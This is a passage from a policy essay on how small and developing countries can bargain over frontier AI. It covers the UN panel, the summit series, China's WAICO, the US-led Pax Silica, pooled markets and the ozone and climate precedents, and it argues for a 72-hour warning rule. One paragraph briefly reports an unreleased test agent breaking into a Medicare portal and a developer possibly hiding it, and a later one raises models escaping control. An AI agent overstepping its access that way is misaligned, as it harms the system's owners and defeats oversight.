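The panel offers a different kind of influence because its members are experts who don't speak for their governments. A scientist from a small country can get a neglected danger into a report that every delegation reads. The panel's co-chairs have declined to recommend policies for fear of politicizing its evidence, so a government that wants the 72-hour rule would have to draw that conclusion itself.

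The main series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and moved to Seoul, Paris and then New Delhi in February 2026, its first meeting in the Global South. The host has unusual influence because it chooses the subjects and the guests. But the series had begun to move away from catastrophic risk before India hosted it. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that the 2025 Paris meeting had already replaced "safety" with "action", and that many people there thought it was more like a trade show.

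A country may gain more as a guest at a small meeting than as a full member of a large one. France involved India, Brazil, Kenya, Egypt and South Korea in the G7 discussions, and invited executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A Kenyan official could in principle raise the 72-hour rule there with someone able to adopt it. But Togo was not invited, and the host can leave Kenya out of the next meeting.

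Togo, Rwanda, Nigeria and Namibia are members of the AI for Good Global Commission, along with other national leaders, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Amazon. The commission has about 44 members. Its task is to widen access to AI and build trust, so it will not write rules for developers. Stokel-Walker reports complaints that it includes nobody from civil society or universities, the people most likely to hear first from those harmed by AI.

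### China's new organisation and its American rival

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed at the end of the month, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Togo.

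By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman as saying that China was still working to get the organisation running and that it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. So it is too early to judge what members will gain.

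WAICO could matter more than another conference, because it will put China, a leading AI power, in a permanent organisation with many countries that use Chinese models, often Alibaba's open-weight ones. If members jointly asked Chinese developers for early notice of dangerous faults, China would have some reason to agree, to keep them in the organisation. But China proposed WAICO, hosts it and will probably fund much of it, and members that want Chinese loans or computing power may hesitate to make requests China would dislike. Whether members can outvote China will depend on the voting and budget rules.

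The United States leads a rival group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten new partners joined in June 2026, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Kazakhstan. An American fund plans to pay for a pilot project with Panama's ports and customs authorities to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. In November, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

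This rivalry gives smaller countries some room to bargain. Kazakhstan has joined both groups and can compare what each offers. The rivalry also divides neighbours who might otherwise negotiate together. In Latin America, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela have signed up to WAICO, while Chile, Argentina, Panama and others have chosen Pax Silica.

### The 118 countries that had joined nothing

In September 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI reported that 118 of the UN's 193 member states took part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. Only the seven members of the G7 took part in all of them. The initiatives came from outside the UN and included the OECD's 2019 AI principles, the Bletchley declaration and a Council of Europe treaty.

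People still cite the figure as if it were current. In a July 2026 commentary for ECNS, a Chinese news service, the Shanghai scholars Hao Shinan and Liu Jiaqi cited it as proof of a participation gap that "remains stark". By then the Dialogue had met, and WAICO had its first signatories. If a new count included the Dialogue, with its roughly 170 countries, at most about 23 countries would be outside every initiative counted.

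The number of countries with seats in international AI negotiations is a poor measure of their influence. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda counted as participants because they signed the Bletchley declaration, a short text that Britain had prepared for the countries it invited. A better measure would be how many of each country's proposals made it into a final text, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

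The advisory body also recommended a capacity development network to link UN-affiliated centres that offer officials training, computing power and data. Such a network could help a small delegation find the engineer it needs during a negotiation. It would be most useful if delegates could reach its experts within hours, since a future training course can't help a delegate who has to answer an objection the same day.

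### What developing countries asked for

The UN held six months of consultations before the Geneva session and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. EJIL: Talk! identifies universal access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, as the one recurring theme in delegations' statements. The delegations gave few details about where states might agree on how to stop AI from threatening peace.

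Developing countries disagreed about human rights. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most of them at the UN, issued a statement that does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay, a member of the Group of 77, wanted AI to rest on international human rights law, as did the European Union and Australia. A joint statement of this kind includes only what all its supporters will accept, so it is a poor guide to what any one of them wants.

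In the UN debates of September 2026, 128 delegations, about two-thirds of the membership, raised AI. Ten years earlier hardly any would have done so. But it is easy for a president to mention AI in a speech, and the requests that dominated in Geneva, for access and help with capacity, would mostly change who benefits from AI, whereas the 72-hour rule would place an obligation on developers themselves.

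Much smaller groups tend to make the decisions about developers. That same month the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. A few days later six American companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. An American executive order of June 2026 had already set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to some models before release.

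No poorer country belongs to any of these arrangements. An American agency might learn from early access that a new model is very good at breaking into old hospital software, and Ghana would find out only if somebody chose to tell it. A small country therefore has good reason to ask the American or Chinese government to pass on warnings it already receives. Either government could agree to this more easily than to imposing a new duty on companies.

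### What poorer countries can bargain with

| Source of power | Could it change how companies develop AI? | What else could it win? |
|---|---|---|
| Votes at the UN | Only indirectly, by making some conduct harder to defend | Funds, training and a lasting forum |
| Markets | Yes, for large countries or groups with identical rules | Lower prices and better support for local languages |
| Minerals | Very little | Revenue and processing plants |
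| Data-centre sites | Yes, for models that companies train or run there | Jobs, taxes and a share of the computing |
| Data work | Slightly, by delaying or improving some training | Better pay and conditions |
| Joint positions | As much as the members' combined votes, markets and sites allow | A stronger claim on all the benefits above |

Votes are the only source of power in which poorer countries have a clear majority. An ordinary General Assembly resolution needs 97 votes if all 193 members vote, and the Global South has more than 130. China's 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building had 143 co-sponsors. A resolution can extend the Dialogue beyond May 2027 or create a fund, but it can't bind OpenAI or the US Congress.

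Countries can gain more influence over developers by combining their markets. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $900,000 a year in the small West African country, and keeping enough staff ready to meet the 72-hour rule would cost $2 million. The company would leave. If twenty similar countries adopt an identical rule, one team can serve them all, and the company will spend $2 million to keep $18 million. But if each country writes its own version and each costs $2 million to meet, the total rises to $40 million and the company leaves all twenty. Identical wording therefore matters as much as the size of the combined market.

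The condition could also cover conduct unrelated to the product on sale. Twenty governments could refuse to buy from any developer that hides a break-in by one of its agents, even if the agent was an unreleased test model like the one that entered the Medicare portal. But a company can give up its customers in twenty small countries and continue to train whatever it likes, while India alone could impose a more serious loss.

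Governments can threaten to restrict exports of the many minerals that chips and data centres need, but such threats suit a demand for revenue or a local refinery better than a demand about how developers train AI models. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines about 70% of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price rose sharply. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so cutting off supplies to influence AI safety would hurt carmakers first.

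A country that hosts data centres has authority over what happens inside them. The economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" for the way bargaining power shifts in mining. A company gets generous terms before it invests, because it can choose among many countries. Once it has paid for a mine, it can't easily leave, and the government can ask for more. AI data centres fit this pattern only in part, because chips lose much of their value within a few years and the company can put the next ones elsewhere. A government should therefore write testing and reporting conditions into the first agreement. Most poorer countries are not yet in this position, because they have few large AI data centres.

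Workers in Kenya, India, the Philippines and elsewhere label data and rate models' answers, which directly affects how those models behave, but companies can easily replace these workers. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped offering work in Kenya with little warning. Workers in several countries would have to organise together to stop companies from moving work to whoever demands less, and they would probably ask for better pay before safer models.

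Regional and political groups can combine these sources of power if their members agree. The African Union's AI strategy and ASEAN's guidelines are both non-binding, which makes a joint threat to exclude a company less believable. The BRICS group, whose members include Brazil, India and South Africa, called in July 2025 for the UN to lead on AI governance. China is also a member, so a BRICS statement is unlikely to demand much of Chinese developers.

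Wiaterek recommends such coalitions in *New Global Governance Window*, but notes that the Group of 77 has sought an equal voice in international bodies since the 1960s with little success. Members' interests also diverge over time. India, which has its own models and a large market, may want to protect its companies, while Malawi may want cheap access to models from any company. A temporary coalition formed around one clause may achieve more than one that tries to agree on everything.

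The value of the $10 million capacity programme discussed earlier depends on whether a new national policy has a one in a thousand or a one in a million chance of affecting AI development. For a small country acting alone, one in a million seems closer. A common rule in twenty markets, or conditions on a large data centre, would raise the chance by an unknown but probably large factor. A longtermist funder therefore has more reason to pay for joint negotiations than for twenty separate national positions.

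### The fund that brought China and India into the ozone treaty

Developing countries have sometimes won money and control in return for their cooperation. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to cut their use of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. It gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply but no firm promise of money, and China and India stayed out. They used few CFCs at the time, but hundreds of millions of their people would soon want refrigerators, and cheap models that used CFCs could have offset much of the richer countries' cuts.

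In London in 1990, the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. It would have $160 million for its first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the committee that runs the fund. They aim for consensus. If they have to vote, a decision needs two-thirds of the total and a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can impose a decision on the other. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion of projects.

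Chesterman calls the protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history and an example of how quickly states can sometimes act. But he thinks AI is a harder case, because it develops quickly and states don't agree about the danger or want to coordinate.

The committee's voting rule would work just as well for an AI fund. The bargain is harder to copy, because China and India could have wrecked the ozone treaty by doing nothing, and most poorer countries can't do the same to an agreement on advanced AI. Their nearest equivalent leverage is the option to host data centres for developers who want to escape strict rules elsewhere. A country could ask for money and early warnings in return for refusing to host them. At the moment few of these countries have enough electricity or chips to make the threat credible, although that could change as sovereign AI projects grow.

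The ozone deal was also easier because scientists could measure CFCs in the air and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. There is no similar measurement of how carefully a developer has tested an AI model, and a company that gives up a dangerous capability may have no replacement to sell.

### How small islands got a number into the Paris Agreement

Small island states had far less to bargain with than China or India. They produce under 1% of the world's greenhouse gases, so threatening to pollute would have given them no leverage. In 1990 they formed the Alliance of Small Island States, which now has 39 members. Lawyers from a small London organisation advised them and sometimes sat in their delegations, so countries with very few specialists could draft and defend detailed texts.

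For years the alliance demanded that governments limit warming to 1.5°C, when most larger countries would accept only 2°C. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. They also asked climate scientists for a report on the 1.5°C limit, and after it appeared in 2018, many governments used it to justify stricter national targets.

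Small island states had a strong voice in the climate negotiations and clearly influenced the text of the Paris Agreement, but their effect on emissions is harder to establish. Global emissions continued to rise after Paris, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. In 1991, Vanuatu proposed on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States that rich countries pay for damage from rising seas. Governments did not agree to set up a fund for such losses until 2022.

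A government campaigning for the 72-hour rule could learn from the islands, which borrowed expertise, agreed on a single memorable number and repeated it for years. But the islands negotiated under a treaty that nearly every country had joined, where decisions need consensus and a few determined delegations can hold up a text. AI has no such treaty. Developers can ignore the Dialogue, and the United States and China can talk to each other without the other 191 members. Above all, the islands had to wait 31 years, which would be too long for a technology that changes every few months.

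### What should a small delegation ask for?

People who put development first think a poor country should use its limited influence to get computing power, open models and training. Hao and Liu argue that for most of the Global South, AI is mainly "an opportunity to be seized". Chen (2026) reports in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* that Mongolia's former president Nambaryn Enkhbayar said at the Shanghai conference that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning". This view has considerable merit. People die because clinics have too few staff, and a country that uses AI widely will have more engineers who can later inspect it.

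It also suits China, which sells the technology. Hao and Liu themselves describe China's domestic rules on algorithms and generative AI as among the world's most developed, so China regulated its own companies without waiting for its people to catch up. Its offer of 5,000 training and seminar places over five years comes to about eight per country per year if 130 countries share them equally. That is useful for a small ministry but not much to receive in exchange for political support.

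Others would put catastrophic risk first. If a model escaped control or helped someone start a pandemic, people would die even in countries that had never bought it, and only the developer or its government could have prevented those deaths. Chesterman argues that the most serious gap in global governance is the lack of red lines against AI that nobody could control or contain. On this view, a delegation that spends the negotiations on training grants is failing to protect its citizens' lives.

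That argument is correct about the stakes but less persuasive about tactics, because a small country has so little power over frontier laboratories. Some governments also suspect that safety is an excuse to withhold technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), whose contributors are mostly Chinese, criticises export controls on those grounds but also supports a UN-centred system to prevent major global risks. Concern about catastrophe is therefore not limited to Western governments, and a country can support red lines while opposing limits on what it may buy.

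Civil society groups in the Global South base their positions on rights and justice. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) says that Southern communities supply the labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI without the power to shape it. The two networks want an end to this extraction, action against corporate impunity, fairer rules for data and public investment in computing. They also want to apply climate law's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which every country has duties but those that contributed most to a problem do more to solve it. For AI, that could mean states with frontier developers pay for testing in other countries.

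This approach has an advantage over the other two because it addresses who gains and who loses within a country. For example, a government could secure cheap computing power in negotiations and use it to monitor its opponents. Many governments will not argue for the approach because it exposes these internal conflicts. A demand to overhaul the whole AI economy also gives delegates little that they could get into a negotiated text within a few days.

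Sceptics think influence in these negotiations hardly matters, since only the United States, China and a few companies decide how advanced AI develops. According to the UN panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Chesterman partly agrees. He complains that writers on global governance keep saying what "we" should do, although the people with power over frontier AI may have no reason to do it. He also notes that companies now make many of the important decisions about what AI to build and when to release it.

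Chesterman says that states, including large countries such as India and Brazil, still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. The sceptics are probably right that Togo cannot stop a training run, but they are much less convincing about contracts, warnings and the terms on which a product enters twenty markets. A rule about warnings could also attract supporters of every other view, since it protects new digital services, reveals dangerous behaviour early and gives victims the facts they need to complain. A small country that can spare its only specialist for just one week might achieve more by sending her to a regional meeting to agree on the exact wording of such a rule than to a meeting in New York with 170 other delegations.
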